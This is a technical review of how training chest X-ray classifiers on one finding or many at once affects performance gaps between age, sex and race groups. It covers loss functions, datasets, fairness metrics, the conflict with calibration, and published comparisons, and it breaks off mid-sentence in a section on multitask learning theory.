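# Multitask and single-task training of chest radiograph classifiers, and their effect on performance gaps between demographic groups

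## Chest radiograph classifiers and how subgroup gaps are measured

A chest radiograph classifier is a program that takes a chest X-ray and returns the probability that it shows a given condition, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. Chest radiography is the most common imaging examination in the world, but in many places few people can read the images. In 2015, for example, Rwanda had 11 radiologists for 12 million people (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). Large hospitals hold hundreds of thousands of radiographs, each with a written report, and neural networks need this kind of data for training.

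Researchers have since found that these classifiers often work better for some groups of patients than for others. A difference in performance between groups defined by age, sex or race is called a subgroup gap. Developers can train a separate network for each condition or a single network for many, and this choice might widen or narrow the gap. Both "multitask" and "gap" have more than one meaning in this literature, so they need to be defined before the two approaches can be compared.

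### From image to probability

A finding is a condition or sign that a radiologist might report. The standard classifier for findings has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into a prediction. The usual encoder is DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with 121 layers. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) compared it with three other architectures and got their best results with it, and much of the later work on subgroup gaps also uses it. Training usually starts from weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained both multitask and single-task networks on radiographs scaled down from roughly 2,000 by 3,000 pixels to 224 by 224.

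Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the features of image $x$, where $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable weights in the encoder. DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 features. The head for finding $t$ multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results with a constant, and passes the sum through the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p_t(x) = \sigma\big(w_t \cdot f_\theta(x) + b_t\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

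During training the network's output meets a label $y_t$, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent. The penalty is binary cross-entropy, which is small for a confident correct answer and grows without limit for a confident wrong one. A single-task model detects finding $t$ and nothing else, and over $n$ training images its loss is

$$L_t(\theta_t, w_t, b_t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_{it}\log p_t(x_i) + (1-y_{it})\log\big(1-p_t(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

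The subscript on $\theta_t$ matters. A developer who wants 14 findings this way trains 14 encoders, which have nothing in common except perhaps their starting weights. A multitask model has one encoder and a head for each of $T$ findings, and its loss is a weighted sum:

$$L(\theta, w_1, b_1, \ldots, w_T, b_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \, L_t(\theta, w_t, b_t)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ sets the weight of finding $t$ in the loss, and $\theta$ no longer has a subscript because all findings share one encoder. An error on pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) changes the effusion head and the encoder but not the pneumonia head. The encoder's update uses the weighted sum of the gradients from all findings. In DenseNet-121, the encoder has about seven million weights and each head has 1,025, so nearly all of the network's weights are shared. Many papers call this arrangement multi-label classification.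 Each finding has its own sigmoid because a patient can have more than one, such as pneumonia and an effusion, at the same time.

In *CheXNet*, an early paper, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) used both losses. They first trained a DenseNet-121 with a single output for pneumonia. Pneumonia is rare in their data, so they weighted each positive image by the share of negatives and each negative image by the share of positives. They then replaced the last layer with one that had 14 outputs and minimized the unweighted sum of 14 cross-entropies, which is the formula above with every $\lambda_t$ equal. They also dropped the class weights and changed the split between training and test images, so comparing the two models does not isolate the effect of multitask training.

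Training details such as loss weighting can substantially affect performance. In *ChestX-ray8*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017) gave positive labels more weight in the loss without changing their eight-finding network. The AUROC for cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) rose from 0.73 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Uncertain labels can also create an unnoticed difference between multitask and single-task training. One option that Irvin and colleagues tested omits the loss term for any finding that the report leaves in doubt and keeps the terms for the rest. Under that rule, an image with a doubtful consolidation still trains a multitask encoder through the other 13 findings, but a single-task consolidation model is not trained on it. In their training data, consolidation was uncertain in 12.8% of studies and positive in 6.8%.

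### The datasets and their labels

Three public collections supply most of the images. The prevalence figures below are those of Yang and colleagues, who excluded some images.

| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert | NIH ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | Stanford Hospital | NIH Clinical Center, Bethesda |
| Images | 377,110 | 224,316 | 112,120 |
| Views | Frontal and lateral | Frontal and lateral | Frontal only |
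| Race of patient | Yes, through a linked hospital database | Yes, in a separate file from Stanford | No |
| "No Finding" | 39.8% | 10.0% | 53.8% |
| Pleural effusion | 20.0% | 38.6% | 11.9% |
| Cardiomegaly | 14.9% | 12.1% | 2.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 3.4% | 8.7% | 4.7% |

All three datasets record age and sex. Older papers often treat race as available only for MIMIC-CXR, because the CheXpert race labels are not included in the main download. The racial groups are also uneven in size. Black patients account for 15.6% of the images in MIMIC-CXR and 5.4% in CheXpert.

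Software extracted the training labels for these images from radiologists' reports. For the NIH collection, Wang and colleagues combined two tools that recognize disease names and added hand-written rules for negation, so that "clear of pneumothorax" would not count as a pneumothorax. The CheXpert labeler finds mentions of each finding in the report, classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and then merges the mentions into one label per finding. Johnson and colleagues ran that labeler and a second one, NegBio, on the MIMIC-CXR reports. The labels contain errors, and "negative" often means only that the radiologist did not mention the finding. In MIMIC-CXR, 45,088 training studies are positive for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and only 937 are explicitly negative; nearly all the others do not mention it.

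CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR each have 14 labels: 12 pathologies, "Support Devices" (tubes, pacemakers and the like), and "No Finding". The CheXpert labeler assigns "No Finding" when a report has no pathology marked positive or uncertain, so this label is determined by the others. A multitask model learns "No Finding" alongside the pathologies whose absence it indicates, while a single-task model learns it from one yes-or-no label per image. The diseases that "No Finding" rules out also vary by dataset, because the NIH dataset uses a different list.

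### Two meanings of "multitask"

In one sense of "multitask," each finding is a task. *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts* (2024) uses one encoder for five conditions, with a separate yes-or-no head for each. The 14-label networks that Yang and colleagues trained are also multitask in this sense.

Many papers with "multi-task" in the title instead add a demographic head to a disease classifier, which predicts the patient's age, sex or race from the same features. Some train the encoder to make that prediction easier, while others train it to make the demographic head fail, in the hope of removing the attribute from the features. *Fair Lung Disease Diagnosis from Chest CT* (2026) adds an adversarial sex head to a classifier for CT scans. DANN (domain-adversarial neural network), one of the methods in Yang and colleagues' experiments, does the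 same for radiographs.

Adding a second disease lets the network use or ignore information about sex, whereas adding a sex head directly trains it to keep or remove that information. The question of joint versus separate training is about predicting several findings with one network, so a result about demographic heads does not settle it.

A third practice looks similar on a diagram but is only a measurement. Yang and colleagues froze their finished disease models and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict demographic group from the features. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) uses the same kind of probe. The probe's performance indicates how much demographic information the disease model encodes, but training the probe does not change the disease model.

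### Error rates in two groups

Turning a predicted probability into a decision requires a threshold. *CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) chooses the threshold for each finding that maximizes the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, on held-out images. *MultiFair* (2025) uses 0.5 for everyone. Using 0.5 to compare two models is risky if they were trained with different losses. With CheXNet's class weights, for example, an output of 0.5 corresponds to a true probability equal to the disease's prevalence, which is close to 1% for pneumonia.

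With a threshold in place, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive images that the model calls positive, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative images that it calls positive. Suppose an effusion model reads 1,000 images from each of two groups:

| | Effusion, called positive | Effusion, called negative | No effusion, called positive | No effusion, called negative |
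|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 160 | 40 | 80 | 720 |
| Group B | 70 | 30 | 45 | 855 |

Group A has 200 patients with an effusion, and the TPR is 160/200 = 0.80. In group B it is 70/100 = 0.70, so the TPR gap is 0.10. The FPR is 80/800 = 0.10 in group A and 45/900 = 0.05 in group B, a gap of 0.05. Overall accuracy is higher in group B (92.5% against 88%) even though the model misses a larger share of its patients with an effusion, partly because group B has fewer of them.

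Equalized odds is the requirement that both gaps be zero. In the notation of Xu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing fairness issues in deep learning-based medical image analysis*, with $\hat{Y}$ for the decision, $Y$ for the truth and $A$ for the group,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \qquad y \in \{0,1\}$$

The version with $y=1$ only, equal TPR, goes by the name of equal opportunity.

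When an attribute has more than two groups, the gap can be defined in more than one way. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in 2020 subtracted the median TPR of all groups from each group's TPR. Yang and colleagues compared two chosen groups per attribute, for instance ages 18–40 and 80–100. In the 2020 study, the TPR gap between the best- and worst-served groups averaged 0.07 for sex, 0.23 for race and 0.25 for age for a 14-finding multitask model on MIMIC-CXR.

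AUROC, which needs no threshold, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Researchers compute it within each group and compare the results. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) takes the difference between each group's AUROC and the overall AUROC, after resampling the test set so that groups are equally represented and disease prevalence stays the same.

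A within-group AUROC does not reflect where the scores lie. If every patient in group B scored slightly lower than a comparable patient in group A, group B's ranking and AUROC would not change, but its TPR and FPR at a common threshold would both be lower. The table above shows this pattern. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, set TPR and FPR aside because a developer can trade one against the other by moving the threshold. Yang and colleagues prefer these error rates because they correspond to decisions about individual patients. Reporting both AUROC and the error rates is sensible when comparing two training schemes, since a scheme might shift a group's scores without changing how well it ranks the patients in that group, or the other way round.

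Worst-group performance is the lowest score among the groups, usually the lowest AUROC. Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. A gap can shrink because the better-served group got worse, which is called levelling down, but worst-group performance cannot improve that way.

### The errors that matter most

For a disease label, most studies of subgroup gaps measure the false negative rate (1 minus the TPR). For "No Finding" they measure the false positive rate (FPR). Both rates capture missed disease, because a false positive on "No Finding" is a sick patient whom the model called healthy. Readers who skim tables of FPR gaps can easily mistake a high FPR on "No Finding" for overdiagnosis.

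Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, gave false "No Finding" predictions their usual name, underdiagnosis, and the usual argument for monitoring them. If a hospital uses the classifier to sort patients by urgency, a patient with a false "No Finding" goes to the back of the queue, whereas one with the wrong disease label still sees a clinician, who can use other evidence to correct the mistake. In their MIMIC-CXR models, underdiagnosis was more frequent among women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those with Medicaid insurance. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found the same problem in a newer foundation model trained on images and text together, with larger disparities than among board-certified radiologists.

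The choice of error measure can change which group appears worse off. In 2021, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured the share of "No Finding" calls that were wrong. This share tended to be lower for women and younger patients, the same groups that had higher FPRs. Young patients are seldom ill, so a "No Finding" call for a young patient is usually right even when the model misses many of those who are ill.

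Setting a separate threshold for each group could equalize their error rates, but the 2021 paper lists several objections. Thresholds are unreliable for small groups, each added attribute multiplies the number of thresholds, and self-reported race has no sharp boundaries. If the groups' curves of TPR against FPR do not cross, matching both rates would require deliberately making the model worse for at least one group.

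### Calibration, and why it conflicts with equalized odds

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that among images with a score of 0.3 about 30% have the finding. It is calibrated within groups if this holds for each group separately. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency. Calibration matters for fairness in its own right because a group whose risk the model underestimates will get too little treatment at any fixed threshold.

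An imperfect classifier generally cannot have both this property and equalized odds when prevalence differs between the groups. Suppose a developer adjusts the classifier in the effusion table so that group B matches group A, with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.10. Group B now has 80 true positives and 90 false positives, so a positive call is right 47% of the time, compared with 67% in group A. A single probability attached to all positive calls would therefore be wrong for at least one group.

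Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the general result for scores of any kind. In place of equal error rates they require that the average score of the sick be the same in both groups, and likewise the average score of the healthy. Call these averages $s_1$ and $s_0$, and let $\mu_g$ be the prevalence in group $g$. Calibration forces the average score in a group to equal its prevalence:

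$$\mu_g s_1 + (1-\mu_g)s_0 = \mu_g, \qquad \text{hence} \qquad \frac{\mu_g}{1-\mu_g} = \frac{s_0}{1-s_1}$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so the prevalences must be equal too. The only exception is $s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$, where prediction is perfect and the division is undefined. The paper also shows that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly equal prevalences or a nearly perfect classifier.

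A model can be calibrated in both groups and still have equal error rates at a single threshold. In the repaired example, suppose the model gave its positive calls a score of 0.67 in group A and 0.47 in group B, and gave its negative calls suitably low scores. It would then be calibrated in both groups and satisfy equalized odds at a threshold of 0.4. But it would have to score patients differently according to their group, and the error rates would differ at most thresholds between 0.47 and 0.67.

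Yang and colleagues found this conflict in real models. Prevalence differed significantly between most demographic groups in their data, and among their "No Finding" models, those with smaller FPR gaps tended to have larger gaps in calibration error (correlations of −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race). If a multitask model has a smaller FPR gap than its single-task counterpart, the next step is therefore to check the calibration of both models within each group.

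## What comparisons of joint and separate training have found

Only one chest radiograph study, by Yang and colleagues in 2024, appears to have trained both single-task and multitask models and examined the subgroup gaps of each. They mainly wanted to know whether disease classifiers use age, sex and race as shortcuts, which are cues that correlate with a finding in the training data without being evidence of it in the patient. Almost all of their numbers come from single-task models. They added multitask models to check whether the same patterns appeared, and they describe that part in much less detail.

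### The single-task models

Yang and colleagues trained separate networks on MIMIC-CXR to detect "No Finding", pleural effusion, cardiomegaly and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The demographic attributes were age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. For each pairing of label and attribute, they used six training algorithms, 12 hyperparameter settings and three random seeds, for a total of 3,456 models. The attribute affects even ordinary training, because each run's stopping point depended on the worst-group AUROC for that attribute.

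One of the six algorithms is ordinary training, which minimizes the average loss and ignores groups. ReSample draws images from each group equally often, and GroupDRO puts more weight on whichever group has the highest loss. Another algorithm averages the network's weights over the course of training. The last two, DANN and its variant CDANN, add an adversarial demographic head, so their models are "single-task" only in the sense that they detect one finding.

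With ordinary training, the models had gaps for every finding and every attribute. The largest gaps were for age, reaching up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. For cardiomegaly, the age gap in true positive rate was about 20 points. Some of the disparity came from differences in prevalence. When Yang and colleagues rebalanced the test set so that age, race and disease rates were uniform, the race gap for "No Finding" and the age gap for cardiomegaly shrank, but other significant gaps remained.

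Yang and colleagues chose these four findings partly because earlier work on MIMIC-CXR, which used multitask models, had found substantial gaps for them. Gaps for the other ten labels could therefore be smaller, and so could any effect of joint training on them.

The study's best-known result concerns demographic encoding, as measured by the probes. Models that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps for it:

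| Finding | Attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|---|
| "No Finding" | Age | 0.82 |
| "No Finding" | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

Yang and colleagues excluded models with a validation AUROC below 0.7, so these correlations are not driven by models that failed to learn the task. The correlations include both models trained normally and models trained to remove demographic information. A training method could change the encoding and the gap separately and still produce the same correlation. All of the models were also single-task, so the correlation does not predict what happens when a developer adds more findings.

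They then plotted every model by its AUROC and its gap and drew the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model beat on both measures. For cardiomegaly and age, ordinary models had high AUROCs and large gaps, while some GroupDRO and DANN models had similar AUROCs and almost no gap. The fronts were steep, so accepting a slightly lower AUROC could greatly reduce the gap. For "No Finding" and effusion, however, the models with smaller gaps had lower average precision and F1 scores.

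Each plot covers 216 models for one finding and one attribute. Their gaps vary widely even though all of them are single-task, so comparing the gaps of one model from each scheme would give only weak evidence about the effect of joint training. A fair comparison would need to use the two schemes' fronts.

### The 14-finding models

Yang and colleagues trained their 14-label networks in the ordinary way and with DANN and CDANN. They left out GroupDRO and ReSample because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of labels. If each group is a combination of a demographic category and label values, 14 yes-or-no labels give 16,384 groups for each category, and most of them would be empty or nearly empty.

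The multitask results were similar to those from the binary task setup. The best ordinary multitask model encoded several kinds of demographic information and had statistically significant gaps across all 14 labels. For every combination of label and attribute, stronger encoding of the attribute was correlated with a larger gap. DANN and CDANN again reduced the gaps with little loss of AUROC.

This is good evidence that joint training does not eliminate subgroup gaps, but weak evidence about whether it makes them larger or smaller. The claim that the results mirrored each other is about patterns, and the article puts the 14-label gaps in supplementary plots without giving any of the numbers in the text. For example, if the single-task model had an age gap of 20 points for cardiomegaly, the multitask model could have a gap of 15 or 25 points and every statement in the previous paragraph could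 still be true.

The two sets of models also differ in how Yang and colleagues selected them. Let $A_{t,g}(h)$ be the validation AUROC for finding $t$ in group $g$ under hyperparameter setting $h$. The selected settings were

$$h_t^{\text{single}} = \arg\max_h \, \min_g A_{t,g}(h), \qquad h^{\text{multi}} = \arg\max_h \, \frac{1}{14}\sum_{t=1}^{14} \min_g A_{t,g}(h)$$

A single-task cardiomegaly model uses the setting that is best for cardiomegaly, whereas a multitask model uses the best compromise over 14 labels. For example, if one setting gives a worst-group AUROC of 0.84 for cardiomegaly and an average of 0.80 over all labels, and another gives 0.81 and 0.82, single-task selection would pick the first and multitask selection the second. The multitask model would then have a lower worst-group AUROC for cardiomegaly even if sharing an encoder had no effect. Single-task training also gets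 12 attempts at each finding, while multitask training gets 12 for all findings together.

Yang and colleagues note that ordinary multitask training had the best overall AUROC but a large gap between groups. They are comparing it with the debiased multitask models, DANN and CDANN, in the same plots, not with single-task training. The single-task plots show much the same pattern, with ordinary training more accurate but less equal than debiased training. The article does not match single-task and multitask models for AUROC or test the difference between their gaps.

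### Results at other hospitals

Yang and colleagues also tested their models, trained on MIMIC-CXR images from Boston, on five other collections, namely CheXpert, NIH ChestX-ray14, SIIM, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. Models with a higher AUROC on MIMIC-CXR generally had a higher AUROC on the other collections, but gaps between groups were much less predictable. For effusion and age, the correlation between a model's gap on MIMIC-CXR and its gap elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps on MIMIC-CXR tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Of the 16 combinations of finding and attribute, five had a negative correlation and three had a positive one below 0.5. Models on the Pareto front for MIMIC-CXR were often no longer on it in the new data.

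A change of hospital can affect one group more than another. For example, a "No Finding" model trained on CheXpert had a 0.1-point sex gap in false positive rate on that dataset, which was not significant. On MIMIC-CXR, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap grew to 3.2 points.

Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing a model when a developer has data from only one hospital. They considered only models whose AUROC was close to that of the best ordinary model. They scored each rule by how much the chosen model's gap in new data exceeded the smallest gap available there, averaged over 42 combinations of dataset, finding and attribute. Choosing the model that encoded the least demographic information worked better than choosing the one with the smallest gap in the original hospital's data. Among the training algorithms, DANN performed best.

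The article describes these external tests only for the single-task models, so it is an open question whether the gaps of multitask models carry over to new hospitals any better. The results also limit what a comparison at one hospital could show, since a training scheme with smaller gaps in Boston might have larger ones in Alicante.

### Why an older multitask audit cannot fill the gap

Few studies compare joint and separate training directly, so readers may be inclined to compare multitask gaps from one study with single-task gaps from another. The obvious source for multitask gaps is *CheXclusion*, the 2020 audit in which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained 14-label models on each of the three main datasets and averaged the results over five seeds. On MIMIC-CXR the average AUROC was 0.834, ranging from 0.718 for fracture to 0.933 for effusion. Women had the lower TPR for 10 of the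 13 labels other than "No Finding", and Hispanic patients had a TPR below the median of the racial groups for nine. The race gap ranged from 0.12 for "No Finding" to 0.44 for pneumonia. A group's share of the patients with a finding did not reliably predict its TPR. Only six of 33 correlations between the two were significant after correction for multiple testing.

For cardiomegaly, the audit found an age gap of 0.44. The single-task models of Yang and colleagues had one of about 0.20 on the same dataset. Read naively, these numbers suggest that joint training more than doubles the gap. But the studies differ in almost everything else as well:

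| | *CheXclusion* | Yang and colleagues, single-task |
|---|---|---|
| Training, validation and test shares | 80 / 10 / 10 | 70 / 15 / 15 |
| Hyperparameters chosen for | Average AUROC over 14 labels | Worst-group AUROC for one finding |
| Training stopped according to | Validation loss | Worst-group AUROC |
| Age gap | Best minus worst of five age groups | Ages 80–100 against 18–40 |
| Cardiomegaly, age gap | 0.44 | About 0.20 |

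The definition of the gap could account for the whole difference. Suppose, for illustration, that a model had TPRs of 0.40 for patients under 20, 0.60 for ages 20–40, 0.78 for ages 40–60, 0.84 for ages 60–80 and 0.80 for patients over 80. The gap between the best and worst groups would be 0.44, and the gap between the oldest group and the 20–40 group would be 0.20, so a single model could produce both published figures.

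The best-minus-worst measure is also sensitive to small groups. Patients under 20 make up 2.2% of the audit's MIMIC-CXR data, and Native American patients make up 0.29% of the data with a recorded race. On the NIH dataset, where 1% of patients are over 80, the age gap for emphysema was 1.00, meaning the model detected every case in one age group and none in another. A gap that large is much more likely with a handful of cases than with hundreds.

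Differences in thresholds also make the results harder to compare. Both of these studies chose thresholds that maximize the F1 score, but Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, trained single-task models with different data splits and used a fixed threshold. The choice of threshold can change the TPR gap between groups even when the model stays the same. For example, if patients with a finding have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1.5 in one group and 1.2 in the other, a threshold of 1.35 gives TPRs of 0.56 and 0.44, a gap of 0.12. A threshold of 0 gives TPRs of 0.93 and 0.88, a gap of 0.05.

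The audit contains one comparison in which the number of findings changes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues pooled all three datasets and trained a model on the eight labels they share. Its average gaps were 0.045 for sex and 0.215 for age, compared with 0.07 and 0.25 for the 14-label MIMIC-CXR model. They plausibly attribute the smaller gaps to the variety of sources. But the pooled model was also trained on nearly twice as many images and six fewer labels, and its average covers a different set of findings, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any of these changes.

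The best-known audit of underdiagnosis has the same limitation. According to the supplement to its preprint, *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues), the models were trained jointly on every label in each dataset, and then only "No Finding" was analyzed. The results therefore describe one output of a multitask model, though they are often discussed as if they came from a classifier trained only on "No Finding".

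### Later work, and what frozen encoders can show

No chest radiograph study published since 2024 appears to have trained both single-finding and multi-finding networks and compared their subgroup gaps. Some studies of newer multitask models do report subgroup results. *CLARiTy* (2025), a vision transformer tested on the NIH data, had almost identical average AUROCs for men and women (0.809 and 0.806 in one version), but its average was much lower for patients under 40 (0.749) than for those aged 40–59 (0.805). Its subgroup analysis compares two versions of the same multitask design.

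*Dataset Distribution Impacts Model Fairness: Single vs. Multi-Task Learning* (2024) is about skin lesions, and its additional tasks are demographic attributes, so despite its title it tests a different intervention. *U-Fair* (2025) compares single-task and multitask training and reports fairness scores, but for detecting depression. Multitask training generally helped on one dataset and hurt accuracy on the other. On the dataset where it helped, reweighting the tasks raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82, but fairness got worse. These results are a reason to expect the effect of multitask training to depend on the dataset, but they are not direct evidence about radiographs.

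The closest recent work on radiographs uses foundation models, which are large encoders trained once and reused for many purposes. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* freezes Rad-DINO, an encoder pretrained on chest radiographs without labels, and trains three kinds of add-on, or adapter, on MIMIC-CXR. It trains each adapter on eight findings jointly, so it does not test a separate adapter for each finding.

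One of its arms is nevertheless close to separate training. In the simplest version, each finding has a linear head that sits directly on the frozen features. With the encoder fixed, the joint loss becomes

$$L(w_1, b_1, \ldots, w_8, b_8) = \sum_{t=1}^{8} L_t(w_t, b_t)$$

and no weight appears in more than one term. Training the eight heads together gives the same result as training them one at a time, apart from shared choices such as when to stop. The second version inserts a small network between the features and the heads, and all eight findings train it. The third, attention pooling, combines features from four layers of the encoder. It has a separate query for each finding, but all findings share its attention weights. It is also far larger, with 37.8 million trainable weights compared with about 600,000 for the second version.

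Accuracy rose with each version, with the AUROC for pneumonia going from 0.791 to 0.812 to 0.855. The subgroup gaps did not follow the same order. The version with no adapter had the most extreme gaps, particularly for race and imaging view. Attention pooling reduced the race gap for lung lesions but had persistently larger race gaps for pneumonia, and the gaps for effusion and pneumothorax hardly depended on the adapter. The second version adds both weights that all findings share and a nonlinear layer to the first. Training eight separate small networks, one per finding, would have separated the effects of these two changes.

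The results on encoding are also mixed. A probe identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.893 from the raw features, 0.809 after the small shared network and 0.946 after attention pooling. Joint training on diseases can therefore come with weaker or stronger encoding of race, depending on the adapter. Pooling only the encoder's early layers gave weaker race encoding than pooling later layers, but some of the largest performance gaps. The adapter study measures gaps in AUROC, whereas Yang and colleagues measured gaps in error rates at a threshold, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the correlations they found. A shift in one group's scores affects only the gaps in error rates.

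Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, measured gaps in both AUROC and false positive rate (FPR) in the same models. They fitted a separate classifier for each of 13 findings to the frozen features of nine public encoders, making 117 models, and set each threshold to give a sensitivity of 0.80 on validation data. Within MIMIC-CXR, none of the 117 had a significant race gap in AUROC, but 107 had one in FPR. In the median model, the racial group with the highest FPR had 12 more false positives per 100 images without the finding than the group with the lowest. In CheXpert, no model had a significant race gap in AUROC, 54 had one in FPR, and the FPR gap in the median model was six false positives per 100 images without the finding.

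They also pretrained 22 encoders on MIMIC-CXR. Some were trained jointly on the labels of all 13 findings, some on images alone, and some on images paired with reports. The race gap in FPR, averaged over the two hospitals, was significant in 73 of 78 models built on jointly trained encoders, 74 of 78 built on encoders trained without labels, and all 13 built on an untrained encoder with random weights. In 364 paired comparisons, changing the pretraining objective, the racial balance of the data or the wording of the reports never significantly changed the race gap in AUROC.

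If even a random encoder leads to FPR gaps of about the usual size, learning several diseases together is unlikely to be their main cause, at least for race and for linear classifiers on frozen features. However, the study does not show what happens when a developer trains the whole network on one finding, because none of its encoders was trained on a single finding. Its null results for AUROC also do not rule out real differences. In MIMIC-CXR, the median race gap in AUROC was 0.060, but a gap typically had to exceed 0.082 to be significant, even before correction for multiple testing.

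## How sharing one network among findings can help or harm smaller groups

Joint training here means training on several findings at once, without a demographic head. A simple argument suggests that, with unlimited data and unlimited network capacity, joint training should leave subgroup gaps unchanged. In practice both are limited, and an effect could come from either limit.

### Why the gaps might not change

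Suppose the number of training images grows without limit and the network can represent any function. Its outputs for one image then put no constraint on its outputs for another, so training minimizes the expected loss separately for each image $x$. Let $q_t(x)$ be the true probability of finding $t$ given the image. The multitask loss at $x$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lambda_t \Big[-q_t \log p_t - (1-q_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

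The derivative with respect to $p_t$ is $\lambda_t (p_t - q_t)/\big(p_t(1-p_t)\big)$, which is zero only at $p_t = q_t$. It doesn't depend on any other finding, and the weight $\lambda_t$ only rescales it. A single-task model minimizes the same term alone, so it also reaches $p_t = q_t$. If two models agree on the probability for every image, they have the same AUROC, error rates and calibration in every group, and therefore the same gaps.

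Those gaps need not be zero. Petersen and colleagues split the expected squared error in a group $g$ into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{bias}^2_g + \text{variance}_g + \text{irreducible error}_g$$

Bias is the distance between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many possible training sets. Variance is how much the prediction changes from one training set to another. Irreducible error remains even for a perfect model, because the image does not contain enough information to determine the diagnosis with certainty. For example, breast tissue can hide part of the lungs on a frontal radiograph, which may make some findings harder to detect in women. Joint training cannot change the irreducible error, so it can change a gap between groups only by changing the bias or variance more in one group than in another. This holds even if some labels are wrong,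 because both multitask and single-task training would converge on the probability of the recorded label, including any mistakes.

Limited data alone does not always make multitask and single-task training produce different predictions. Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, studied linear regression tasks that share a layer of $r$ features. If $r$ is at least the number of tasks, there is a joint optimum in which every task has exactly its single-task solution, however few examples it has. This result may not carry over to DenseNet-121, even though it has 1,024 features for 14 findings, because many different settings of a deep network's weights fit the training data about equally well. The setting that training reaches depends on the starting weights, the order of the images and the choice of checkpoint, and adding findings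 to the loss changes the path training takes.

In practice joint training can make a large difference to accuracy. Achituve, Diamant and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Uncertainty for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained a 34-layer network on NIH ChestX-ray14, once for each finding and once for all 14 with equal weights. These are some of the AUROCs, averaged over three seeds:

| Finding | Trained separately | Trained jointly |
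|---|---|---|
| Emphysema | 0.633 | 0.880 |
| Mass | 0.621 | 0.821 |
| Nodule | 0.589 | 0.759 |
| Hernia | 0.765 | 0.913 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.770 | 0.852 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.822 | 0.827 |

Rare findings tended to gain more, but cardiomegaly gained much less than pneumothorax despite being rarer in this dataset, perhaps because an enlarged heart is easy to see.

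The separate models look weak, however. An AUROC of 0.59 for nodules is not far above chance, and a developer who cared only about nodules would probably have adjusted the training to improve it. Achituve and colleagues used the same set-up for the separate and joint models, which is even-handed but may suit joint training better.

Another comparison on the same dataset shows this problem more clearly. *DeepChest* (Mohamed, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss for infiltration of 1.26 with separate training and 0.46 with joint training. Infiltration is present in 17.7% of the images, so a model that gave every image a probability of 0.177 would have a cross-entropy of about 0.47. If the reported losses are ordinary unweighted ones, the separately trained model did far worse than this constant prediction, and the jointly trained model did hardly better than it.

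Neither paper reports results by demographic group. A higher overall AUROC could come from every group equally, or mostly from the largest.

### More labels for the same patients

The usual theoretical case for joint training is that several tasks can split the cost of learning an encoder. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015), in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, made this precise. They consider $T$ tasks with $n$ examples each, a shared encoder $h$, and a separate head for each task. The excess risk is the trained model's true loss, averaged over tasks, minus the lowest loss that any encoder and heads of the same kind could reach. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

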